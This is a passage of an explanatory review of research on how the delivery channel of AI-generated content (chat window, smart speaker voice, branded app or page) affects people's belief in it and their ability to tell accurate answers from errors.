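# How the delivery channel shapes trust in AI-generated content

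## What a delivery channel is and how it could change belief

A delivery channel is the interface, medium or document through which content reaches a person, such as a chat window, a loudspeaker, an app or a letter. Psychologists have compared channels since the 1930s, at first mostly to learn whether a speech persuades people more when they hear it than when they read it. These comparisons matter more now that a single language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar products, can write for every channel an organisation uses.

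A model might write this advice for someone whose claim for housing benefit has failed: "You have one month from the date of the decision to ask for a review." The person could read those words in a chat window a second after asking, hear them from a smart speaker, see them in the benefit office's own app under its logo, or get them by post on headed paper. If the real limit is fourteen days, whether the person misses the deadline depends on how far they believe the advice and whether anything prompts them to check it. The channel could affect both. The person can reread a letter, unlike speech from a smart speaker. The chat window, unlike the letter, answers a question they have just asked. The app and the letter carry the name of a public body.

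### Source, channel and message

*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) describes three standard categories in credibility research. Source credibility concerns who sends the information, media credibility concerns the channel that carries it, and message credibility concerns how accurate, believable and trustworthy a person judges a particular piece of content to be. In the housing example, the source is the model or the office that adopted its output, the channel is the loudspeaker, and the message is the sentence about one month.

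An experiment can measure these judgements separately. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) gave participants the same short answers either as text from a search engine or as speech from a smart speaker. Each answer was credited to a reputable website, a less reputable one or none. After each answer, participants rated how well "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. They rated the search engine or speaker as a whole, and each website by name, only at the end.

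A rating of a whole system roughly measures general trust, which is how trustworthy a person says a channel or system is overall, before judging any particular content. It is a poor measure of message credibility. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, found that participants generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots and voice assistants, but rated identical passages as more credible when they seemed to come from ChatGPT or Alexa than from Wikipedia. Reliance, by contrast, means acting on content or adopting its answer. A claimant who writes the wrong deadline in her diary has relied on the sentence that gave it, whatever she would tell an interviewer about chatbots. Both studies collected ratings and did not observe what people did afterward.

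The best-known early experiment on credibility, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), varied the source. History students at Yale read four articles on current disputes, each ending with the name of its supposed author or periodical. One article was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had called trustworthy five days earlier. Others saw the same text attributed to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, which 1% had called trustworthy. Across the four articles, the share of cases in which a student moved towards an article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away, was 23.0% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones. Students learned equally many facts either way, averaging about 3.3 correct answers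 out of four.

Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, to roughly 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer spontaneously connected them with the name, a pattern psychologists call the sleeper effect. The main analysis rests on only 61 students, and the 36-point gap for submarines was slightly reversed for an article on the future of cinemas. Nobody read the articles without a name, so it is unclear whether trusted names raised belief or distrusted names lowered it.

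This influential result is about sources, not channels. Every student read a printed booklet in the same classroom, and only the name at the foot of the page changed. A label stating that AI wrote a text likewise changes what the reader knows about the source without changing the channel.

Studying a channel requires keeping the words and the named source the same and changing only the medium. Chaiken (1975) did this in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, using an easy and a difficult version of one persuasive message. People read the message, heard it on tape or watched it on video. The easy version persuaded most on video and least in writing, while the difficult version persuaded most in writing and least on tape. Chaiken proposed that people must first understand a message and then accept it, and that print helps with the first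 step and a visible speaker with the second.

The older comparisons that Chaiken reviewed had less clear results. In a 1934 study, speeches delivered in person shifted attitudes more than the same speeches over a loudspeaker, and print shifted them least, but none of the average shifts was statistically reliable. Another early study compared an anti-war lecture with an anti-war pamphlet, but the texts differed, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the medium. Wiegman, in *Communication modality and attitude change in a realistic experiment*, presented an interview with the leader of the Socialists in the Dutch parliament by television, radio or newspaper. The interview changed attitudes, and the medium made no difference.

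Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, a chapter of a textbook on persuasion, conclude from this literature that no channel has an overall advantage. Instead, the channel changes how much other factors affect persuasion. In a 1983 experiment they describe, by Chaiken and Alice Eagly, a likeable speaker was more persuasive on video than in audio or writing, and a dislikeable speaker was less persuasive on video. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, an experiment with a mobile phone advertisement, found that the source's likeability mattered more when people heard the advertisement and its expertise mattered more when they read it. A reasonable first guess is therefore that which channel people believe more for AI-written content will depend on the content and on who seems to be responsible for it.

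Outside the laboratory, changing the channel usually changes the content too. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message* (2016) argues that the medium affects what people write, because media differ in how much time they leave for deliberation and how present the audience feels. Gaiser and Utz note that smart speakers usually read out a single result, while search engines list many. Experiments that keep the wording identical isolate the effect of the channel, but they depart from ordinary use.

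People also do not always distinguish the source from the channel. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, points out that people talk of getting something "off the computer", as if the device had produced it. In an earlier experiment he cites, participants rated identical news stories higher in quality when they believed the computer had chosen them than when they believed news editors had. The benefit office's app raises a related difficulty because it changes the interface and adds the office's name at the same time. Its logo is an authority cue, a feature of the channel that people take as a sign of reliability. Comparing the app with a bare chat window measures the combined effect of the interface and the logo, unless the experimenter also tests the app without the logo.

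### Why the channel might matter

Sundar's own account, the MAIN model, is named after four capabilities of digital media: modality (text, sound or picture), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity, and navigability (how people find their way through the content). Each capability provides cues. A cue triggers a mental shortcut, or heuristic, that lets people judge quality without inspecting the content. In Sundar's example, a shopping site's offer of live chat suggests good service, which in turn suggests good information. This happens only if the person registers the cue, can readily recall the heuristic and finds it relevant to the situation.

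According to the model, each channel would affect belief in the sentence about the deadline in a different way. A human-sounding voice may create social presence, the sense of dealing with a person. A plain chat window may suggest a machine without opinions or interests. The logo in the app invokes the rule of thumb that official bodies are knowledgeable. The closest match for the letter on Sundar's list is the old-media heuristic, by which people trust a web page more when it is laid out like a newspaper, because newspapers have a reputation for careful editing.

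The list is long, however, and its items have conflicting effects. A novel interface may impress people or seem like a gimmick. A voice that strengthens social presence weakens the impression of mechanical objectivity. Sundar accepts this and says that the direction of an effect depends on the content and the situation. The model is therefore much better at explaining a channel effect after the fact than at predicting one. Gaiser and Utz based their study on the model but still left open whether speech or text would do better, because earlier results conflicted.

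Another explanation concerns how much effort people put into judging a message. Two standard theories of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, distinguish between examining a message's content carefully and judging it quickly by surface features. People examine a message carefully when they are able to and when the topic matters to them. The channel mainly affects ability. A reader can go back over "one month" and compare it with the decision notice, while a listener has to notice it as it is spoken. This explanation leads to a more specific prediction than Sundar's. Careful examination exposes errors but doesn't undermine true statements, so a channel that makes it harder should mainly raise belief in false statements.

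Its weak point is that researchers disagree about which channels demand more effort. Gaiser and Utz cite work on teaching in which spoken material reduced mental effort, but also a study of virtual assistants in which people thought less about typed replies than about spoken ones. The person's stakes also matter, since a tenant who may lose her home has a reason to check the deadline whichever channel delivers it.

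The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation bears on chat windows in particular. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that talk is normally a cooperative effort in which participants expect one another to follow certain maxims. The maxims of quality, under the heading "Try to make your contribution one that is true", are "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Hearers assume that a speaker is following these rules unless something indicates otherwise, so a speaker who quietly breaks one is liable to mislead them. Grice explained this assumption by saying that people learn to follow the maxims in childhood and find it easier to tell the truth than to invent lies. He also hoped to show that the assumption was rational, since conversation benefits people only if they mostly follow the maxims, but he admitted that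 he had not yet done so.

Anderl and colleagues extend the idea to machines. An agent that replies turn by turn may lead people to apply the habits of human conversation, including the presumption of truthfulness. The maxim about evidence is the relevant one, because a language model can produce a fluent sentence about a deadline without adequate evidence for it. Grice's theory does not by itself predict that people will believe a chat window more than a page, because readers expect encyclopedias and official letters to be truthful too. That prediction also assumes that conversational form evokes this expectation more strongly than print does, which only experiments can support. Grice did consider basing the maxims on a kind of tacit contract between people engaged in a joint task, and he remarked that letter writing fits awkwardly with that basis, but he set it aside.

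### Channel effect and discernment

Two simple differences of means make these accounts testable. Let people rate the same statements in channel A and in channel B. The channel effect is the difference in average belief between the two channels:

channel effect = mean belief in A − mean belief in B

Discernment is a difference within one channel:

discernment = mean belief in accurate content − mean belief in inaccurate content

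The change in discernment from B to A equals the channel effect on accurate content minus the channel effect on inaccurate content. If a channel raises belief in both by the same amount, discernment does not change. The invented figures below compare a plain page with two other channels, using a scale from 1 to 7 and equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate statements.

| Channel | Accurate statements | Inaccurate statements | Average | Discernment |
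|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Channel that lifts everything | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Channel that lifts mainly errors | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

Both of the other channels have a channel effect of half a point over the plain page, but they change belief differently. One raises ratings for all statements equally, so people can still tell true from false as well as before, and a reader who knows about the increase can subtract half a point to recover the plain-page ratings. The other mainly raises ratings for inaccurate statements. Subtracting half a point there gives 4.6 for accurate statements and 3.4 for inaccurate ones, so the reader believes accurate statements too little and inaccurate ones still too much.

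The share of errors matters too. Suppose nine of every ten statements are true. The channel that raises belief in every statement equally then adds 4.5 points in total to the true statements and 0.5 to the false one. The channel that mainly raises belief in errors adds 0.9 points to the true statements combined and 0.9 to the false one. A uniform increase can still do harm, since it may raise belief in a false deadline enough that somebody acts on it, but most of the added belief goes to true statements.

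The pattern in the bottom row does occur. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed participants two true and two false health texts, formatted for some as an online article and for others as a conversation with ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings were 3.17 for true texts and 2.17 for false ones in the article format, and 3.09 and 2.56 in the ChatGPT format. Discernment fell from about 1.0 to 0.53. The overall difference between formats was only 0.15 points, too small to tell from chance, so comparing overall averages alone would have missed the drop in discernment. The size of that drop is uncertain because the study used four texts, shown as still images, and a sample made up mostly of women and students. The article also had a photograph, which the conversation lacked.

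### The practical argument in four premises

Concern about channels usually leads to a proposal about disclosure, which means telling the recipient, by a label, a spoken notice or other means, that AI produced the content. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Channels change belief in identical content.
2. The change is not matched by a difference in accuracy.
3. Disclosure reaches the reader or listener.
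4. Disclosure corrects the error in belief.

The conclusion is that organisations should disclose in every channel that their content is AI-written, and that this will undo the channel's effect on belief.

Some people support disclosure without assuming that channels change belief. Huschens and colleagues found that participants rated texts about equally credible in all of the study's interfaces. The researchers took this as a sign of too little caution and called for labels, though they doubted that labels would be enough. The argument for disclosure based on channels does assume that channels change belief, and each step of it needs a different kind of evidence.

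The claim that channels change belief requires a nonzero channel effect on accurate content, inaccurate content or both. The claim about accuracy concerns the content that each channel carries in practice, since the experiments use identical wording across channels and so hold accuracy constant. If an office has a caseworker check every letter but has nobody check the chat replies, it is sensible for a claimant to believe the letter more. Whether disclosure reaches people depends on what they see, hear and keep. A notice on a settings page, or one spoken before the listener was paying attention, may reach nobody. To correct the error, disclosure has to lower belief in false statements more than in true ones, or at least bring people's expectations of accuracy closer to the real rate, a match that researchers call calibration.

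## Answers heard in a voice

The experimental evidence that the delivery channel affects belief is strongest for speech. The main evidence is two smart speaker experiments by Gaiser and Utz. Other experiments on reading and listening support parts of their result and conflict with the rest.

### The same answers, read and heard

Gaiser and Utz recruited 399 people living in Germany for the first experiment and 398 for the second, which repeated the first. They told participants that the answers came from a new service called Yoursearch, described to one group as a search engine and to the other as a smart speaker. The search engine group read a single result laid out like a search snippet, while the smart speaker group heard a recording in the voice of Amazon's Alexa. Everyone judged two answers on health, two on plain facts such as the number of bones in the body, and two on what to do in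 a particular situation. One answer in each pair was accurate and the other contained false information. For example, participants received correct advice on stopping a nosebleed and false advice to feed a wolf if they met one.

Listeners gave the answers an average credibility of 5.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, and readers gave them 5.44. Divided by the typical spread of individual scores, this gap is 0.26 (a measure called d), so a randomly chosen listener would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time. The second experiment produced almost the same gap, 5.75 against 5.54 (d = 0.25). Listeners also trusted the service as a whole more than readers did in the first experiment, but in the second the difference was small enough for chance to explain (p = 0.06).

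Listeners were worse than readers at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. According to the averages stated for the first experiment, readers rated their belief in accurate answers at 5.79 and in inaccurate ones at 5.16, a difference of 0.63. Listeners' ratings were 5.79 and 5.48, a difference of 0.31. On these figures, the voice raised belief in inaccurate answers by 0.32 but did not change belief in accurate ones.

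Those figures probably contain an error. The article lists the same average and spread for accurate answers in both channels. Each person judged three accurate and three inaccurate answers, so the overall average should be halfway between the averages for accurate and inaccurate answers, but it isn't. The article's regression model, which estimates the averages from the individual ratings, matches the overall figures and implies a smaller loss.

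| Figures used | Channel | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, stated averages | Read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| | Heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| First experiment, regression model | Read | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| | Heard | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, stated averages | Read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| | Heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

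The two experiments agree closely when the model's figures are used for the first. In both, discernment was a little over a third lower among listeners. The voice raised belief in false answers by about 0.3 points and in accurate answers by about 0.1, though the latter increase could be chance. Speech therefore came close to the pattern in which a channel mainly raises belief in errors.

Part of that pattern may come from the rating scale. Accurate answers already scored close to 6 out of 7, so a voice had less room to raise their scores. The accurate and inaccurate answers also concerned different questions, and three of each is a small sample. Because the researchers called the service a smart speaker for one group and a search engine for the other, the comparison also reflects what people already thought of those products.

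Readers, too, rated the false answers more than 5 out of 7, well above the midpoint of 4, so most of the belief in false answers did not come from the voice.

Another result contradicts the theory that people examine a message more carefully when its topic matters to them. Participants who found a topic relevant were worse at distinguishing accurate from inaccurate answers than those who did not. Gaiser and Utz suggest that the first group skimmed because they thought they already knew the answer. Another possible explanation is that participants rated the information's relevance after reading or hearing it, and those who spotted bad advice may have called it irrelevant for that reason.

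### Answers that name no source

Smart speakers often omit the source of an answer. Gaiser and Utz cite an audit of Alexa which found that most of its answers to news queries had unknown sources. Their own experiments tested whether the omission matters.

In the first experiment, the effect of the source depended on whether people read or heard the answer, which statisticians call an interaction. Readers rated answers with no source 5.37, close to the 5.30 they gave answers with a less reputable source and below the 5.65 they gave those with a reputable one. Listeners rated answers with no source 5.79, almost the same as answers with a reputable source (5.80) and above those with a less reputable one (5.40).

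The interaction did not replicate (p = 0.17). Listeners in the second experiment again believed answers with no source (5.91) about as much as answers with a reputable one (5.81), but this time so did readers (5.58 and 5.60). However, the regression estimate for the no-source answers in that experiment does suggest a difference between the channels (p = 0.006), so the evidence that listeners are more forgiving of missing sources than readers is mixed. The finding that listeners believe both kinds of answer about equally is firmer because it appeared in both experiments. In the first experiment, the contrast between the channels was also sharper among people who cared little about the topic, but this result did not replicate either.

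For *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues*, Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken (2025) surveyed 803 regular users of voice assistants in Germany. Asked to imagine an assistant answering questions about climate change, COVID-19 or politics, respondents rated the importance of hearing its sources at 5.3 out of 7. Gaiser and Utz reconcile such stated preferences with their own result by proposing that people use a source when they hear one but don't notice when it is missing.

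Another possible explanation is that many listeners treat the assistant itself as the source. Greussing and colleagues cite research in which people regarded voice assistants as sources of communication in their own right, not merely as channels. Listeners who think Alexa itself is telling them something may not wait for the name of a website. Under either explanation, naming sources aloud would help mainly by lowering belief in answers from poor sources, since naming a reputable one did not make listeners believe an answer more.

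### Adding a voice to text on a screen

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,165 American adults clicked through twenty prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking in a simulated chat system. Every participant saw the replies as text in speech bubbles, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Independently of the voice, the researchers varied whether the system introduced its replies with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found."

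Participants who heard the voice rated the replies as slightly more accurate. The voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by roughly a fifth, but the effect varied by topic and was about half as large for medications as on average. The voice did not change how trustworthy participants found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere.

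There was little reason to expect a voice to change the answers about risk, because that question was about how bad an error would be, which depends more on the topic than on whether the person believes the reply. The null result on checking is more informative. It suggests that people can find a spoken answer slightly more accurate and still be just as ready to verify it, although participants only stated an intention and had nothing to verify.

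The article overstates the statistical certainty of the effect on accuracy. It gives a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, of 0.004 for accuracy, compared with 0.03 for risk and 0.04 for checking, even though all three involve the same participants and similar variation between them. If the true figure for accuracy is also about 0.03, the effect is roughly three standard errors from zero and probably real, but the differences between topics are much less certain. Cohn and colleagues also did not vary whether the replies were correct, so their experiment cannot show whether the voice affected discernment.

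### Why listeners might believe more

Utz has offered two explanations for the smart speaker results: people presume truthfulness in conversation, and spoken words are hard to check because listeners can't reread them. The first explanation doesn't fit the experiments well, because participants played recordings and never spoke to the device. Anderl and colleagues studied conversational form more directly.

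Cohn and colleagues' listeners had the full text on the screen, so the inability to reread cannot explain what the study found. Evidence from weather forecasts supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), 109 people played the manager of a road maintenance company. They used a forecast of the night's lowest temperature to decide whether to spend $1,000 of a fictional budget on salt or risk a $3,000 penalty if the roads froze. Salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Some participants read the forecast, some heard it in a synthetic voice and some saw a chart.

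People who heard the forecasts trusted them 9 to 17% more than people who read them, on a measure that combined clarity, accuracy and usefulness. Listeners could replay the forecast as often as they liked, so the extra trust did not depend on being limited to one hearing. However, they played it only once in 72% of trials.

The extra trust did not improve the listeners' decisions. They were less willing to pay for salt than people who saw charts, so they took more risks. In a second experiment with 396 people, listeners did not make riskier decisions, and Stokes and colleagues reported higher trust in speech only in comparison with charts. The evidence that people trusted speech more than text, and that speech changed what they did, therefore comes only from the first, smaller experiment.

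The idea that listening takes more effort has better support, but only for longer material. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested a system that answered factual questions from Wikipedia and was wrong half the time. Online workers accepted or rejected each of 40 answers, gaining 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. With each answer, the system gave its confidence and a supporting extract, either a single sentence or the whole passage. Each combination of channel and extract had 75 workers.

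Readers made the right decision 77.6% of the time and listeners 70.4% when given the whole passage, which took 30 to 40 seconds to hear. When given the single sentence, which took about 15 seconds, readers were right 74.7% of the time and listeners 75.6%. Nearly 65% of the listeners thought the whole passage was too long, while over 85% of the readers thought it was the right length. Listeners were also less accurate, at 71.3%, when a single sentence of the same length contained more information.

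These results measure reliance, since workers acted on the answers and had money at stake. They suggest that listening makes errors harder to catch when people have a lot to keep in mind, but not when the message is brief. Gaiser and Utz found lower discernment even with answers short enough for a search snippet. Incentives may explain the difference, because workers who lose money on every wrong answer have a reason to concentrate that participants who only rate credibility lack. González's listeners also had the system's stated confidence as a clue, which an ordinary smart speaker doesn't provide. People at home often listen while doing something else, so they are likely to pay less attention than participants in either experiment.

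A voice may also make a machine seem human, leading people to trust it as they would a person. Cohn and colleagues found some support for this: participants who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like, and participants who rated it as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. But if seeming human increased trust, the voice should also have raised overall trustworthiness ratings, and it did not. Participants who liked the system may instead have rated it higher on both measures.

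Research with human speakers makes this explanation even less convincing. In *Language modality influences risk perception*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) had 984 people in three studies read or hear about the advantages and disadvantages of technologies. The spoken versions were recordings of real people reading in a neutral tone. In the first study, listeners judged five new technologies, such as vaccine strips, to be less risky than readers did (5.21 against 5.57 on a scale from 1 to 9) and more beneficial (7.58 against 7.19). Neither difference was reliable alone, but the gap between benefit and risk was reliably wider among listeners. The second study found the same pattern. Everyone in the first study had seen the speaker's photograph and heard him give the instructions, so the readers also had a person to associate with the words.

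Geipel and colleagues attribute the effect to feelings. Listeners liked the new technologies more, which partly accounted for their more favourable judgements. The evidence that liking came first is limited, because liking a technology and judging it beneficial are closely related and either could cause the other. In the third study, speech made no difference to judgements of familiar technologies such as nuclear energy and pesticides, about which people already had opinions. If AI answers work in the same way, a voice will matter most when the listener knows little about the subject and is least likely to catch a mistake. But participants judged whether the technologies were good or dangerous, not whether what they had heard about them was true.

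No single explanation covers all these results. Effort explains the trouble with long spoken passages but not the higher accuracy ratings when a voice reads out text already on the screen. Warmer feelings could explain higher ratings in general, but there is no obvious reason they would help false answers more than true ones. The loss of discernment that Gaiser and Utz found could come from both, with the voice raising ratings slightly overall and also making errors harder to notice, but none of these experiments separates the two effects.

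### Experiments that found no advantage for speech

Some comparisons favour text or find no difference. Gaiser and Utz describe a study of WhatsApp messages by Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021), which found that people believed video more than audio or text, with no difference between audio and text. False messages were also no more believable in audio than in text. Two older studies of online news found that people rated text more favourably than audio or video.

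Someone who receives a forwarded WhatsApp message, unlike someone using a smart speaker, has not asked a question, and the message does not come from a device presented as knowledgeable. If sound alone raised belief, it should have done so on WhatsApp too, so the null result suggests that the smart speaker effect depends partly on the assistant, or on what people expect of one.

Those expectations can also count against a voice. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people a scenario in which a virtual assistant made a recommendation through a smart speaker, through a smartphone's voice or as text on the phone's screen. The text persuaded people most, and the smart speaker made them most concerned about security. Unlike a simple fact, a recommendation raises the question of whose interests the assistant serves. The experiment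 measured persuasion and concern, so it does not contradict the finding that people judge spoken facts to be more accurate, but it does show that an organisation cannot assume a voice will make all its content more convincing.

### The choice of voice

Unlike text, a voice suggests an accent, age and gender. Gaiser and Utz used only Alexa's voice, did not report these characteristics, and acknowledge that some participants may have recognised it. Cohn and colleagues used one female American voice. Because each experiment used a single voice, the results cannot separate the effect of hearing an answer from the effect of hearing it in that voice.

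How a voice sounds affects how much people trust it. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people invested more money with a system that had a standard southern British accent than with one that had a Liverpool or Birmingham accent, but only when the system gave them good returns. Stokes and colleagues review studies in which faster speech seemed more credible and was more persuasive. A cloned voice that listeners mistake for a particular official's is a separate problem, because it changes who appears to be speaking.

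The few experiments with more than one voice suggest that some features of a voice don't affect trust. Geipel and colleagues used a male and a female speaker in their second study and found the same effect of speech with both. But both speakers were in their twenties and had a standard Midwestern accent, which the researchers chose to avoid the loss of trust that foreign accents can cause. Stokes and colleagues slowed the synthetic voice on certain words, inserted pauses, lowered its pitch and, in one version, gave it the rising tone of a question. None of these changes reliably affected how much people trusted the forecast, which is discouraging for designers who want a voice to sound unsure when the answer is uncertain. In González's study, about half of the workers who heard an answer with no supporting information said that the voice should change with the system's certainty.

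### Newer voices

All of these experiments predate the voice modes of current AI systems, which converse, pause, say "mm-hm" and adapt to the user's way of speaking. More natural speech might strengthen the impression of a human speaker and also be easier to follow, leaving the listener more attention for the content. Users can now interrupt to ask where an answer comes from, which they couldn't do with a recording.

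Research from 2026 suggests that people still readily believe spoken answers, but does not establish that they still find speech more credible than text. Gaiser's doctoral dissertation, defended in March 2026, again reports that people find identical information more credible when they hear it than when they read it, even without a source. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an account by IWM, the research institute where Gaiser worked, reports that smart speaker users rarely question the answers they get. Gaiser sees promise in interactive features for checking answers, provided that people use them. Because Gaiser also co-authored the 2024 experiments, the dissertation does not independently confirm them.

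In a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) told participants that half of a simulated AI system's answers were wrong and had them decide whether to believe each one. The 36 people who read the answers in a chat window believed 64.7% of them. In a separate study, 34 people who heard answers in a synthetic voice believed 68.2%. The 3.5-point difference is in the expected direction, but the samples were small and participants were not randomly assigned to reading or listening. More strikingly, even the readers believed about 15 percentage points more answers than they had been told were correct.

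Knowing that a voice is artificial may not make listeners more careful. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people, and those who knew that AI had made it reported less need to check its facts. The evidence is weak because the study was small and used only one podcast, but we would expect the opposite result if listeners trusted synthetic speech because they mistook it for a person.

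*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) tested several recent synthetic voices but measured preference instead of belief. People compared alternative AI replies to 100 prompts, either as text or as audio, and for some prompts readers and listeners preferred different replies. The overall difference between text and audio judgements was between 11 and 13 points for three of the voices and about 4 points for a fourth. The fourth result was too small to distinguish from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that this voice differed from the others. Stray formatting caused some of the disagreement, because readers could skip it but listeners had to hear it. The paper also proposes, as a hypothesis for later testing, that content people can verify does better in writing and content about experience does better in speech. If so, the advantage of a voice could depend on the kind of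 answer, which none of the experiments on belief has tested with a current voice mode.

Spoken AI answers still contain errors that listeners may miss. beSpacific's *ChatGPT and Gemini Fail to Stop their AI Voice Tools From Spreading False Claims* summarises an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The voice tools of ChatGPT and Gemini advanced false claims about topics in the news around half the time, while Amazon's Alexa+ appeared to have effective safeguards. Because the audit targeted false claims, it does not measure how often these products are wrong in everyday use, but it does show that accuracy can differ greatly between assistants that a listener might find equally believable.

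## Answers given in a conversation rather than on a page

A smart speaker answers questions aloud, so it combines conversation with sound. A chat window also answers questions, but in text that people can reread. Comparing a chat with a page that has the same wording therefore tests whether conversation affects belief when there is no sound.

Anderl and colleagues made the closest comparison, finding that people were worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones in a conversation than on a page. The evidence is strong for spoken conversations but less certain for typed ones.

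### One text in three forms

Anderl and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in which 1,222 participants in the UK received short answers to general-knowledge questions. One group read each answer in a screenshot that looked like a Wikipedia page. Another watched a screen recording in which someone asked ChatGPT the question and the answer appeared as if typed live. A third watched a video of someone asking Alexa, which spoke the answer.

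The content was identical in all three forms. Half of the answers each person received were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. Some errors were contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject. For example, the flawed answer about wolves correctly recommended making loud noises but said the purpose was to avoid the wolf's notice. Unlike in Gaiser and Utz's experiments, some participants saw an accurate answer on each topic and others saw a flawed one.

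Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. The channel's effect on these ratings had a partial eta squared of 0.11 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second. This statistic compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

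With the other factors set aside, the channel accounted for about 11% of the differences between people's ratings in the first experiment and 3% in the second. Anderl and colleagues describe their effects as small to medium. People rated Alexa's answers as more credible than the page in both experiments, and more credible than ChatGPT's in the first, but not reliably so in the second.

Part of the drop from 0.11 to 0.03 may come from a change of topics. The second experiment left out wolves, a topic people had found less credible than the others. It also left out the number of bones in the body, because people had rated the accurate version slightly below the flawed one when it came from ChatGPT or Alexa.

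The channel also affected discernment, with a partial eta squared of 0.03 in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second. The two experiments gave consistent results for speech but not for chat.

| Comparison | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against page | Lower discernment with voice (p < 0.001) | Lower discernment with voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice against chat | Lower discernment with voice (p = 0.02) | No reliable difference (p = 0.665) |
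| Chat against page | No reliable difference (p = 0.212) | Lower discernment with chat (p = 0.029) |

Anderl and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to spot when reading and harder to spot in conversation. A typed chat involves both, so it should fall between the page and the voice, and small chance differences would then decide which gaps reach statistical significance. The two comparisons of chat with page seem to point in the same direction, since the researchers based their prediction for the second on the result of the first. Combining their p-values gives roughly 0.015. Typed conversation therefore probably does make errors harder to notice, but two experiments with four to six topics are too little evidence to show how much harder.

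### Brand names and reputations

In the second experiment, half of the participants got their answers from an unbranded chatbot, voice assistant or online encyclopedia. Removing the names had no detectable effect on credibility (p = 0.97), on the differences between channels (p = 0.91) or on how the channel affected discernment (p = 0.86). This is good evidence that the names "Wikipedia" and "ChatGPT" mattered little. But the unbranded page still looked like an encyclopedia and the unbranded chatbot still typed out its replies, so participants may still have had expectations about encyclopedias and chatbots.

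When the researchers asked about those expectations directly, participants in both experiments reported the most general trust in encyclopedias, the reverse of the pattern for particular answers.

Each participant rated all the sources side by side but judged answers from only one, so nobody read a passage on both Wikipedia and ChatGPT and called the Wikipedia version less believable. Rating a list of sources encourages people to think about reputations, whereas someone judging a single passage may think only about the passage.

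In *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 users, whose answers suggest that those reputations rest mainly on whether the information seems complete and whether anyone seems to control what gets published. Readers can't see that control in a passage, so it may affect their opinion of Wikipedia without affecting their judgement of a paragraph about appendicitis.

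A good reputation could even lower belief in a flawed passage, because people who expect an encyclopedia to be correct may find a contradiction more jarring there than in a chat. This would explain the difference in discernment even if conversation had no effect. Anderl's experiments can't rule it out because the page was always an encyclopedia.

### Why another experiment found no difference

Huschens and colleagues gave 606 people four short texts in a Wikipedia layout, in a ChatGPT layout or as plain text, which has no reputation of its own. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three formats. For competence, which included accuracy, the median was 4.25 in the ChatGPT layout, 4.29 in plain text and 4.33 in the Wikipedia layout. Reading times and mistakes on comprehension questions did not differ reliably either. The researchers had calculated that about 400 to 480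 people would be enough to detect a small effect, so a small sample does not explain the result.

One possible explanation is that Huschens and colleagues used still images, which may have made ChatGPT seem less conversational than Anderl's recordings of live typing. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) tested the effect of typing on its own by asking 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool that added text to their document at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. At the highest speed, a short sentence appeared in less than a tenth of a second.

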